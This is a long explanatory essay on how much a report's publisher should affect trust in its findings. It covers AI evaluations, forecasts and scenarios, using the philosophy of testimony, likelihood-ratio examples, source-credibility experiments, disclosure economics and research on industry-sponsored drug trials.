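# How much the publisher of an evaluation or forecast should affect trust in its findings

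## What does it mean to trust a finding because of who published it?

Source credibility is how much reason a source's identity gives a reader to believe what it reports. Philosophers study it as part of testimony, which covers anything a person comes to believe on someone else's word, from a stranger's directions to a laboratory's published results. People who read about artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on testimony because few of them can rerun a test on a large model and nobody can yet check a claim about 2030. Many of them judge a finding by who published it.

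The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of five stories, written for policymakers, about how AI could develop by the end of the decade. A reader can infer from the publisher's name that the writers could call on many experts and had no model to sell, though they work for a government with policies of its own. A company, by contrast, might post a table of test results on the day it releases a new model, with that model ahead of its rivals in most rows. Knowing that the company published the table, a reader can infer that the testers know the model better than anyone outside the company, and that the company earns more if the scores look good. How useful either inference is depends on what the publisher did, what kind of claim it made, and what sort of trust the claim calls for.

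### Publisher, author, funder and endorser

A name on a report's cover can belong to any of four parties. The publisher decides to release the report and issues it under its name. The author does the work and writes it up, and the funder pays for it. The endorser states support for the report, which may mean it thinks the findings are true, only that they are useful, or only that they should be released. When a company tests its own model and posts the scores, it usually fills all four roles.

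The organisation that publishes a report may not be the one that wrote it, as with *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a report on what the British public thinks about AI skills. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) wrote it as employees of Ipsos, a polling company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and a programme at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport supported the research, and the report appeared on the government's website. A notice at the front states that the team followed its own hypotheses and methods and that the findings "do not represent UK Government views or policy". A newspaper that wrote "government finds" would name the wrong author and imply an endorsement the government did not give. The government's name on the report suggests only that officials thought the question worth supporting and allowed the findings to be published.

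An apparent endorsement can mean little more than permission to publish. Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) wrote *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* as staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the title page names an official who authorized the paper "for distribution". That phrase means the official approved the paper's release, not that they endorsed anything in it. The IMF also issued the same paper as a separately numbered country report, so a reader who comes across both versions may well count the same evidence twice.

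The quality of the work depends mostly on the author, but the publisher determines whether an unwelcome result becomes public, and a funder can influence which questions are studied. A report may also take individual claims from other sources. For example, the Government Office for Science bases one statement about the risk of misuse on a press release from Anthropic, an AI developer, so readers of the government document are relying on the company for that claim.

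### Evaluations, forecasts and scenarios

An evaluation reports a past measurement, such as a model's score on a test. Another team can show the score is wrong by rerunning the test on the same model with the same settings and getting a clearly different score, or by finding mistakes in the answer key. A score can pass both checks and still be a poor guide to what the model can do outside the test. In that case, the error is in what people concluded from the score rather than in the measurement.

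A forecast is a claim about the future that can turn out right or wrong, ideally with a probability attached. Readers can check it by waiting, although one outcome rarely shows whether the forecaster is reliable. If she gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, she can fairly reply that she expected to be wrong three times in ten. It takes many such forecasts to show, for example, that the events she rates at 70% happen only half the time.

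A scenario describes a possible future for planning, usually without giving a probability. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are and expects the real future to include elements of each, so hardly anything that happens by 2030 could count against the set as a whole. A critic can still object that a scenario contradicts itself, or that the set leaves out a future planners needed to consider. Scenario documents may also contain ordinary forecasts that could prove wrong, such as the Office's expectation that a few companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI.

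Trusting the publisher of an evaluation means believing the reported result. Trusting a forecaster means adopting their probability, or at least moving towards it. A scenario has no result or probability to believe, so readers can only trust that its story is coherent and worth planning for.

### Competence, honesty and stake

David Hume (1748) argued in *Of Miracles* that people believe witnesses because of their reliable memory, their inclination to tell the truth and their shame at being caught in a lie. He thought suspicion reasonable when witnesses "have an interest in what they affirm". The same considerations apply to a publisher's competence (its ability to get the answer right), its honesty (its willingness to report what it found, including the parts it would rather leave out) and its stake (what it gains or loses from one finding rather than another).

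A publisher can do well on any one of these and badly on the rest. A university group with no commercial interest might set up a model badly and publish, in good faith, a score that is far too low. A developer's engineers might know exactly how to run the test but dishonestly publish only the best of ten results. A gossip columnist may have nothing to gain from either version of a story and still never check which is true. A company with a lot of money at stake in a result can still hire careful people and publish what they find.

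A stake in a finding can also bias it without anyone lying. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman makes this point in *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople should choose between experts. His example is a witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly, and whose reputation depends on giving strong testimony at each trial. Her opinion may be sincere and still biased. He also cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of this gap could arise without distortion, though, if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs they already have good reason to think will do well.

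In AI, arguments about stake usually concern the difference between a first-party evaluation, done by the maker of the system being evaluated, and a third-party evaluation, done by a body that neither makes the system nor works for its maker. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency, describes the trade-off between them. A company has better access to the relevant material, and in March 2024 the agency judged that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, though that judgement is now old for this field. But companies "may be more forgiving" of themselves than outsiders would be. The agency also noted that many internal evaluations never become public, and that pressure to publish them might make firms examine themselves less rigorously. It concluded that both kinds are important and that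 self-assessment alone is unlikely to be enough.

The two labels leave out some of what a reader might want to know about independence. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish developing an evaluation from conducting it, and acknowledge that the boundary sometimes blurs. They consider development by a government alone, a government with contractors, outside groups funded by grants, and the AI companies themselves. So an outside body might run a test that an AI company designed, or an AI company might run one that a government wrote. It therefore helps to know who chose the questions as well as who ran the test. Finding out how accurate first-party scores are in practice requires measurement, which is why the research institute Epoch AI has checked developers' scores.

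### Why rely on anyone's word?

Few philosophers hold the strict sceptical view that readers should not believe a finding they cannot check. In *Testimony*, Gelfert (2018) observes that most writers in both main camps accept testimony as an important source of knowledge, and that they argue about how and when people learn from it.

Hume held that trust in testimony rests only on experience. People find that reports usually match the facts, and they should believe a new report as firmly as that experience warrants. He wrote of evidence in general that a hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave a person doubtful, while a hundred cases with a single exception give fairly strong assurance. On this view, readers should trust a publisher only as far as its record, or the record of similar sources, shows it to be reliable. Philosophers now call this position reductionism because it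 reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien, 2020) treats reductionism as one interpretation of Hume.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary, thought Hume had the order backwards. In *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid described an inborn "principle of credulity", a disposition to believe what other people say. If credulity came from reasoning and experience, he argued, it would have to grow as they grow. Yet it appears "almost in infancy", and people only later use reason to tell good teaching from bad. Reid's modern followers hold that a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker unless the hearer has a reason not to.

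The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the standard difficulties with each view. A Humean who wants to establish that people generally tell the truth must either check one person's word against another's, which is circular, or check far more facts in person than anyone has time for. Some Humeans require only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion, but even that seems too much to ask of a small child listening to a parent or a traveller asking a stranger for directions. Reid's followers have a rule that appears to permit too much, including belief in an anonymous blog post, as long as the reader knows nothing against it. Some philosophers therefore combine the two views, for instance by requiring positive reasons from adults but not from children.

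The disagreement matters less for published reports than it might seem, because a publisher's visible stake in the result is plausibly a reason for doubt that suspends Reid's default of belief. Both sides then want evidence about the source. They still disagree about whether to believe an unfamiliar publisher with no obvious interest in the result before it has a track record, as Reid's followers would and Hume's would not.

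Goldman leaves the question of defaults open, because evidence about a speaker can strengthen or cancel trust on either view. He imagines a driver who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver may well have some right to believe the descriptions, but he loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Default trust is also no help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can believe both. For that case Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

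- The arguments that the experts give. A layperson often cannot judge the technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman warns that a practised debater can fake some of this.
- Agreement from other experts, which adds nothing if the others merely repeat what the first one said.
- Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials.
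- Interests and biases. These are often among the easier things for an outsider to discover, except where a whole field shares the same bias.
- Track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all.

Goldman argues that people who cannot judge an expert's claims when they are made can still score the expert's track record, because some claims become easy to judge later. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Forecasts about AI also become checkable if they are worded precisely. Scenarios without probabilities mostly do not, and a test score can be checked only if somebody runs the test again.

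A publisher's name can be evidence about its credentials, interests and track record, but the reader has to read the document to judge its arguments. Judging credentials and track records also takes some skill, because a person who does not know a field may misjudge which credentials count in it or which past successes were difficult.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Probability theory offers a way to say how strong such evidence is. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means even odds, or 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A reader who learns of the report multiplies:

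odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can do a certain task, and a publisher then reports that it can. If the publisher would issue that report 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the report is four times as likely if the claim is true. The reader's even odds therefore become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the publisher would report success whether or not the claim was true, the probability stays at 50%. Poor competence, dishonesty and a stake in success can all weaken a favourable report by making it more likely to appear when the claim is false.

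Goldman uses this ratio to show when a second expert's agreement adds evidence. To get the combined ratio for two agreeing reports, multiply the first expert's ratio by the probability that the second expert agrees with the first when the claim is true, divided by the probability that she agrees when it is false. If she agrees 40% of the time whether or not the claim is true, this factor is 0.4/0.4, or 1, and her agreement adds no evidence. If she worked independently and her report has its own ratio of 4, multiplying it by the first expert's 4 gives 16, which takes a reader who began at even odds to about 94%.

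To calculate a likelihood ratio for a publisher, we need to know how often it reports success when there was success and how often it reports success when there was none. These rates are hard to find. The 38% and 5% in the cancer-drug study are only the shares of each group of studies that came out unfavourable, and they don't separate the drugs that deserved an unfavourable verdict from those that did not.

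## How far should a publisher's name move a belief?

The likelihood ratio of a publisher's "safe" verdict is the share of safe products it calls safe divided by its false-pass rate, the share of unsafe products it calls safe. If a careless laboratory and a dishonest one have the same two rates, a bare verdict of "safe" is equally strong evidence from either.

### A developer and an independent tester

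Take an invented developer that calls 98% of its safe products safe, and 60% of its unsafe ones. Its engineers know the product well, but it wants to sell, so it settles most doubtful results in its own favour. An independent tester, also invented, calls 90% of safe products safe and 20% of unsafe ones. It has less access to the product and raises more false alarms, but it lets fewer dangerous products through. For a reader who starts at even odds, the likelihood ratios work out like this:

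| Report | From the developer | From the independent tester |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.98/0.60 = 1.6, so 62% safe | 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, so 82% safe |
| "Unsafe" | 0.40/0.02 = 20, so 95% unsafe | 0.80/0.10 = 8, so 89% unsafe |

The bottom row uses the failure rates. A developer that passes 60% of unsafe products and 98% of safe ones fails 40% of the unsafe products and 2% of the safe ones.

A "safe" report is much stronger evidence when it comes from the tester than from the developer. An "unsafe" report is stronger evidence when it comes from the developer, even though the developer misses most of the dangerous products, because it hardly ever calls a product unsafe by mistake. For the developer, "unsafe" is an adverse report, meaning a finding that goes against its publisher's interests. A company with a bad result has every reason to look for a fault in the test before telling anyone, so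 if it still publishes the result, it probably looked and found none.

This only works if the developer rarely raises false alarms. In the example, it catches half as many unsafe products as the tester (40% against 80%), so its bad news is stronger evidence only if its false-alarm rate is less than half the tester's 10%, or below 5%. If the developer wrongly failed 10% of its safe products, its bad news would leave the reader only 80% confident that a product was unsafe.

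The reader also has to identify the publisher's interest correctly. An AI company that calls its new model dangerously capable may be making an awkward admission to regulators, but it may also be advertising the model's power to customers. If the company gains from the alarm, its report doesn't go against its interest and deserves no extra weight.

The developer's bad news is strong evidence partly because it is rare, but the developer is still not the better source overall. Out of 100 products, half of them safe, the developer would call 79 safe, and 30 of those would be dangerous. The tester would call 55 safe, and 10 of those would be dangerous.

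When the developer and the tester disagree, the reader multiplies their likelihood ratios, provided their errors are independent. A reader who began at even odds should end up 82% confident that the product is unsafe if the developer says "unsafe" and the tester says "safe", and 83% confident that it is unsafe if the verdicts are reversed.

The publisher's name matters most to readers who are undecided. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the product is safe would end up 20 percentage points more confident if a "safe" verdict came from the tester rather than the developer. A reader who starts at 1% would rise to 1.6% after the developer's verdict or 4.3% after the tester's, and one who starts at 99% would end up above 99% in either case.

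### Doubt about the publisher

Readers often don't know what kind of publisher they are dealing with. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company would say "safe" whatever its tests found. Otherwise it reports its results honestly, and its tests pass 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. The company says "safe". The probability of that report if the product is safe is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965

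and if the product is unsafe it is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37

The likelihood ratio is 0.965/0.37, or about 2.6, which raises the reader's probability from 50% to 72%. If the reader had been sure the company was honest, the ratio would have been 9.5 and the probability would have risen to 90%.

Better tests would hardly help. Even perfect tests could only raise the top number to 1 and lower the bottom one to 0.3, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.3, about 3.3, and the reader's belief can't rise above 77%. In general, if a publisher has probability d of giving good news regardless, the likelihood ratio of its good news is at most 1/d. Repetition doesn't raise this limit, because a company that would say "safe" regardless would say it ten times as readily as once. A company in this position would gain more by reducing readers' doubt from 30% to 5%, which raises the limit to 20, than by improving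 its tests.

The ceiling applies only to "safe" reports. An "unsafe" report must have come from honest testing, because a company that always says "safe" would never issue one. The ratio for an "unsafe" report is therefore 0.90/0.05, or 18, however much the reader doubted the company beforehand.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, describe a similar limit in a more general model, where an unreliable source weakens the link between the truth and the report. In one illustration, they gave a source a 60% chance of being reliable and strengthened its evidence up to a likelihood ratio of about ten trillion. Belief levelled off, whereas the same evidence from a fully reliable source pushed it towards certainty.

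### What a report does to trust in its publisher

The company's "safe" report should also change what the reader thinks of the company. At even odds, honest testing would produce a "safe" report 52.5% of the time (the average of 95% and 10%), while a company that always says "safe" would produce one every time. The chance that the company is honest therefore falls from 70% to

(0.7 × 0.525) / (0.7 × 0.525 + 0.3) = 55%

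When the company vouches for its next product, the reader starts with a doubt of 45% instead of 30%, so the company's good news can multiply the reader's odds by at most 2.2.

If the product later turns out to be safe, the chance that the company is honest goes back up to 69%, slightly below where it started, because a company that always says "safe" would have been right too. If the product turns out to be unsafe, the chance drops to 19%. A company therefore can't build much of a reputation by correctly vouching for its own products. Publishing an "unsafe" report would help far more, because in this model it proves that the company doesn't always say "safe".

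These results depend on what an untrustworthy publisher does. In a well-known model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source is no better than a coin flip. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) explains how a reader revises trust under this model. Trust rises when a report fits what the reader already believed and falls when the report is surprising. Suppose the reader gives the source a 70% chance of being reliable. That chance rises to 81% if the source asserts something the reader thought 90% likely, and falls to 58% if it asserts something the reader thought 30% likely.

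It is reasonable to model an incompetent publisher's findings as coin flips, but a publisher with a product to sell is better modeled as always reporting good news. If a little-known research group reports what everyone expected, that is slight evidence of its competence. A company's announcement that its product is fine, as everyone expected, is not evidence of competence, because the company would have said so anyway.

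If readers trust publishers less for surprising reports, those who are wrong about the facts will lose trust in the publishers who are right. Further reports from independent sources can correct this. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, the first source to assert something unlikely loses credibility, but regains it as others say the same. Madsen and colleagues tested this on volunteers and found that their trust ratings fell and recovered in the same way. Trust fell again when the volunteers learned that the sources shared a background, such as training at the same poor school.

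### Do people weigh sources this way?

Hahn and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people combine the quality of an argument with the reliability of its source as probability theory requires. The theory predicts an interaction, meaning that the effect of better evidence depends on who presents it. If people just added points for a good source to points for good evidence, there would be no interaction.

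In the first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short conversations in which one person tried to convince another of something. In one, the speaker claimed that a new drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The speaker mentioned either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10. Both the source and the amount of evidence had large effects on the ratings, and the source had the larger effect. Fifty experiments in *Science* also scored higher than expected from adding the two effects together. This interaction was statistically significant but far smaller than either main effect.

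The second experiment measured changes in people's own beliefs. In it, 120 undergraduates said how much they thought an energy drink called Fizz would raise their energy levels, before and after reading an argument for it. The strong argument gave ingredients and test results, the weaker one relied on praise from athletes, and the weakest talked about the bubbles and the name. Each argument came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email. Source and argument strength again interacted significantly, but the source made a significant difference only for the argument that relied on athletes.

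Hahn and colleagues argue that this fits the theory, because a more reliable source can change a belief by more or less depending on where on the scale the reader starts and how strong the evidence is. That is correct, but it means that several other patterns of results would also have fitted the theory. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real differences for the strongest and weakest arguments.

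Ratings also showed some sign of a ceiling. People's average belief was only 7.6 out of 10 even after they read the strong argument from the watchdog. Hahn and colleagues note that people often avoid the ends of a scale, although similar studies of theirs had produced more extreme ratings. They also say their scale was too coarse to calculate the likelihood ratios people implicitly used. The experiments are good evidence that people don't simply add source and argument together, but they can't show whether people give a source the right amount of weight. The experiments also didn't test adverse reports, since neither the watchdog's message nor the email went against its source's interests.

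Other work suggests that people sometimes distrust sources too much. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, distinguish an uninformative source, whose reports should change nothing, from an "anti-reliable" one, whose reports are evidence for the opposite. In an earlier paper with the same title, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) asked 91 people to rate claims before and after learning who made them. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a specialist nurse or a drug addict. Across all the claims, belief rose by an average of 1.9 points out of 10 when the source was reliable and fell by 0.72 when it was not.

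Hearing a claim should lower a reader's belief in it only if the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true, and few publishers are that unreliable. Even the hypothetical developer, which passes 60% of its unsafe products, passes a larger share of its safe ones, so its "safe" verdict is still weak evidence of safety. A reader who becomes more worried after hearing a company's good news has usually overcorrected, unless the company left out something it would be expected to mention.

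### What a publisher leaves out

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied how a favourable statement can lower belief because of what it omits. In their example, if a maths teacher's reference for a student who wants to study mathematics says only that he is punctual and polite, the reader will suspect that he isn't much good at maths. In their model, a source can say yes, say no, or say nothing on the question that matters. Silence counts against a claim when the source would be more likely to stay silent if the claim were false than if it were true. If the source knows nothing about the question, silence is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change the reader's belief.

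They tested this on 95 undergraduates, who rated from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept the applicant. Students lowered their ratings when the maths teacher said only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". They raised them when the same remark followed strong praise of his mathematics. The remark had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was only just significant on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed test.

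Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee would be to mention or omit the applicant's ability if the applicant were good at maths, and if he were not. They used the answers to predict each student's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.43, which they call a good fit. The model gets the direction right, but its predictions account for less than a fifth of the variation between students.

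The same reasoning applies when a company publishes its model's scores on most of the well-known tests but leaves one out. If it would leave out a good score 10% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 7 in favour of a bad score, which raises a reader's probability of a bad score from 50% to 88%. But if there is also a 50% chance that the company never ran the test, the omission is 55% likely for a model that would do well and 85% likely for one that would do badly. The ratio drops to about 1.5, and the reader's probability that the model would do badly rises only to 61%.

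Grossman (1981) takes this kind of reasoning to its limit in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. He imagines a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague. If he says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think like this does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never see the buyer again.

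Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will be vague only if that leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the truth would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must be right on average, so his opinion can't be too high either. In equilibrium, the salesman hides nothing that would change the buyer's opinion.

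If this held for published evaluations, readers could treat every missing result as the worst possible one, and publishers would soon stop leaving results out. It depends on several conditions that often fail:

- Readers must know that the publisher has the information. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Later models drop this assumption, and sellers with bad news can then hide among those who have no news at all.
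- The claims must be cheap to make and to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast that he is the best ulcer specialist in the world, which no patient could verify. A score on a named test is more like the diamond's weight, and "our model is safe" is more like the boast.
- Readers must be able to take in everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reader could apply this to a launch-day table that shows ten test results out of a possible fifty.
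- Readers must know what the publisher wants. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studies a seller who earns more on some objects than on others, and a buyer who doesn't know which. The seller reveals information partly to steer the buyer towards the profitable ones. Forcing her to reveal her profits removes that incentive, so she may reveal less about the objects, and the buyer can end up worse off.

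Readers must also be suspicious enough of silence, and many aren't. In a laboratory game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), people with private information could choose whether to disclose it. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Publishers can therefore benefit from leaving out bad results, even when an attentive reader would see through the omission. When a reader knows that a publisher is withholding a result, the omission probably deserves more weight than the reader would instinctively give it.

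### What if nobody knows the rates?

A reader can apply this arithmetic to a single report even though nobody knows exactly how often a given company would call an unsafe product safe.

A reader who thinks a false-pass rate is equally likely to be 30% or 90% should use 60%, since that is the overall probability that an unsafe product would pass. A bigger problem is that readers can choose rates to suit themselves. Someone who dislikes a company can pick a high rate to justify ignoring its good news, and a loyal customer can pick a low one.

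One way to guard against this is to try a wide range of rates and see which conclusions change. The table below shows the results for a developer, again starting from even odds. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe products that the developer wrongly calls unsafe.

| False-pass rate | Chance of safety after "safe" (false-alarm rate 1–10%) | Chance of danger after "unsafe" (false-alarm rate 10%) | Chance of danger after "unsafe" (false-alarm rate 5%) | Chance of danger after "unsafe" (false-alarm rate 1%) |
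|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69–71% | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 60% | 60–62% | 80% | 89% | 98% |
| 80% | 53–55% | 67% | 80% | 95% |

A developer's report that its own product is safe is weak evidence throughout, and its strength depends almost entirely on the false-pass rate, the share of unsafe products the developer would pass. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" report can't exceed 1 divided by that rate. If a reader starts at even odds and is confident that the developer would pass at least four in ten unsafe products, a "safe" report can't raise their belief that the product is safe above 71%, whatever the other figures are.

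Bad news is also stronger evidence than good news in every row. This holds for any publisher that does better than chance, as long as the share of safe products it passes and the share of unsafe products it passes add up to more than 100%. Such a publisher would call more than half of all products safe if only half were. A reader can easily believe this of a company assessing its own products without knowing either rate.

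It is less certain that the developer's bad news should count for more than the independent tester's. The tester's "unsafe" verdict raised the reader's belief to 89%, while the developer's could raise it to anywhere from 67% to 98%, mainly because a small change in the false-alarm rate makes a large difference. To give a company's bad news more weight than an outsider's, a reader needs reason to think the company rarely raises false alarms, such as evidence that it repeated the test before publishing or delayed a profitable launch because of the result. A bad score from one hurried run doesn't deserve the extra weight, even if the company was embarrassed to publish it.

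## If the data and methods can be inspected, does the publisher still matter?

Many people think it is unfair to discount a finding because of who published it. Textbooks on reasoning call this mistake either an ad hominem argument, which attacks the person making a claim instead of the claim itself, or the genetic fallacy, which judges a claim by where it came from. A tobacco company's calculations can be correct even though it wants to sell cigarettes. On this view, a reader who has the data and methods should study those and ignore who published them.

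The charge of ad hominem is fair against someone who says a study must be false because a drug company paid for it. It is much weaker against someone who says only that the company's study is less convincing than the same study from a university would be. Theorists of argument disagree about this more modest claim, as *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (Bhatai and Oaksford, 2015) explains. One school treats an argument as a discussion with rules. Attacking the speaker's character breaks those rules, so it should not change the listener's belief. Another school applies probability theory, and lets the attack lower belief if the speaker's character bears on whether the claim is true. Bhatai and Oaksford ran an experiment in which people's beliefs shifted in ways the rule-based theory could not explain, though those people may have been reasoning badly.

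Probability theory also supplies a better argument for ignoring the publisher than either of the textbook fallacies does.

### When the argument makes the source irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, made this argument in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines that Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. If neither explains himself, Arthur can reasonably think Barry's statement 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. Then both give full technical cases that are equally good, and Arthur looks up the references and finds that they check out. As long as Arthur can follow the arguments, Barry's fame should now give his statement a minor advantage at most.

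An expert's opinion is evidence because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. A listener who already has the arguments gains little from hearing that an expert found them persuasive. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%, but once they see the sprinkler running, they should put it at 90%, whether or not it is night.

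Probability theorists call this screening off. Evidence E screens off a source S from a claim H when

P(H | E and S) = P(H | E)

where the bar means "given". Adding the source to the evidence leaves the probability of the claim unchanged. For a reader who already has the evidence, the source's name has a likelihood ratio of 1.

When readers can check every step of a short mathematical proof, it doesn't matter who published it. Suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and offers as proof that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone who can multiply can check this, so the proof is as convincing from a convicted fraudster as from a professor. But only a few people can follow every step of a two-hundred-page proof, and everyone else has to trust the author or someone who has checked it.

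Yudkowsky thinks readers can never stop relying on authority completely. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, and long experience helps people judge the steps in an argument that nobody can reduce to mathematics. If he and E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about probability, he would trust it slightly more coming from Jaynes, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But he thinks a good argument easily outweighs this advantage, and mentions an error of Jaynes's that he could prove with algebra.

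These exceptions are small because they concern honest experts who differ in how much they know. A publisher that can choose what the reader sees creates a bigger exception.

### What the reader of a study doesn't see

The paper a doctor reads about a clinical trial depends on the company's choices as well as on the drug. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, two dice fall independently, so knowing one number doesn't help someone guess the other. But if they also know that the dice add up to 7, seeing a 6 on one means the other shows a 1. A favourable paper is like the total, because it could come from a good drug or from a company that picked out its good results. Information about the company therefore changes what a reader should conclude about the drug.

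Two papers can match word for word, with the same data and the same sound methods, and still warrant different levels of confidence if one publisher selected which trial to publish. Suppose a well-run trial favours 80% of drugs that work and 5% of drugs that don't. A university runs one such trial and would publish it whatever it showed. If it favours the drug, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a reader who started at even odds should be 94% confident that the drug works. A company runs four such trials and publishes one that favours the drug, if it gets one. The chance of at least one favourable trial in four is 99.8% for a drug that works and 18.5% for a drug that doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 5.4, and the reader should be only 84% confident. If the company had published all four trials, the reader could have weighed the results without needing to know who ran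 them.

A company also makes choices before a trial begins. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996, researchers without company sponsorship pooled earlier trials and concluded that the herb worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. Critics complained that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest advocates didn't expect it to help such people. Both findings could be correct. A reader with the complete trial data could confirm that the herb failed in those patients, but couldn't learn from it why Pfizer chose to study them.

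After seeing the results, researchers also choose which ones to report. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, describes a study that compared the plans for 274 trials, submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s, with the reports published later. Which outcomes the researchers reported depended partly on statistical significance, and they were less likely to report significant harms in trials where those harms were more common. They denied withholding anything. A reader with only the published reports could not have detected the omissions, because the evidence was in the original plans.

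Even a paper's authors may not have seen all the study data. American Medical News (2012) printed recommendations that medical journals and drug companies had drawn up together to make industry research more credible. One was that authors should be able to get the complete study data, and to attest that they had. This recommendation would be unnecessary if authors always had the data.

AI developers have similar choices about which benchmark scores to publish. Medical researchers have studied the effect of such choices for far longer, and in thousands of trials.

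### The Cochrane review

The largest summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

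The reviewers mostly reported risk ratios. A risk ratio is how many times as common something is in one group as in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The table compares industry-sponsored studies with the rest.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
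| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The review has no overall base rate, so turning the ratio of 1.27 into percentages means assuming one. If 50% of the other studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones did, with a confidence interval of 59% to 69%. If the base rate was 30%, the industry figure was 38%. The ratio can't apply where more than 79% of the other studies are favourable, because the industry figure would exceed 100%.

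*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. These high rates do not necessarily mean that anyone cheated, since trials of good drugs also produce favourable results.

The usual quality checks would not have warned a reader that industry studies came out favourable more often. The Cochrane team found no difference between industry studies and the others in how researchers randomised patients, concealed the next assignment from the people recruiting them, or followed patients up, nor in selective reporting of outcomes. Industry studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who is getting which treatment, so a reader using these checks would have rated them at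 least as highly as the others.

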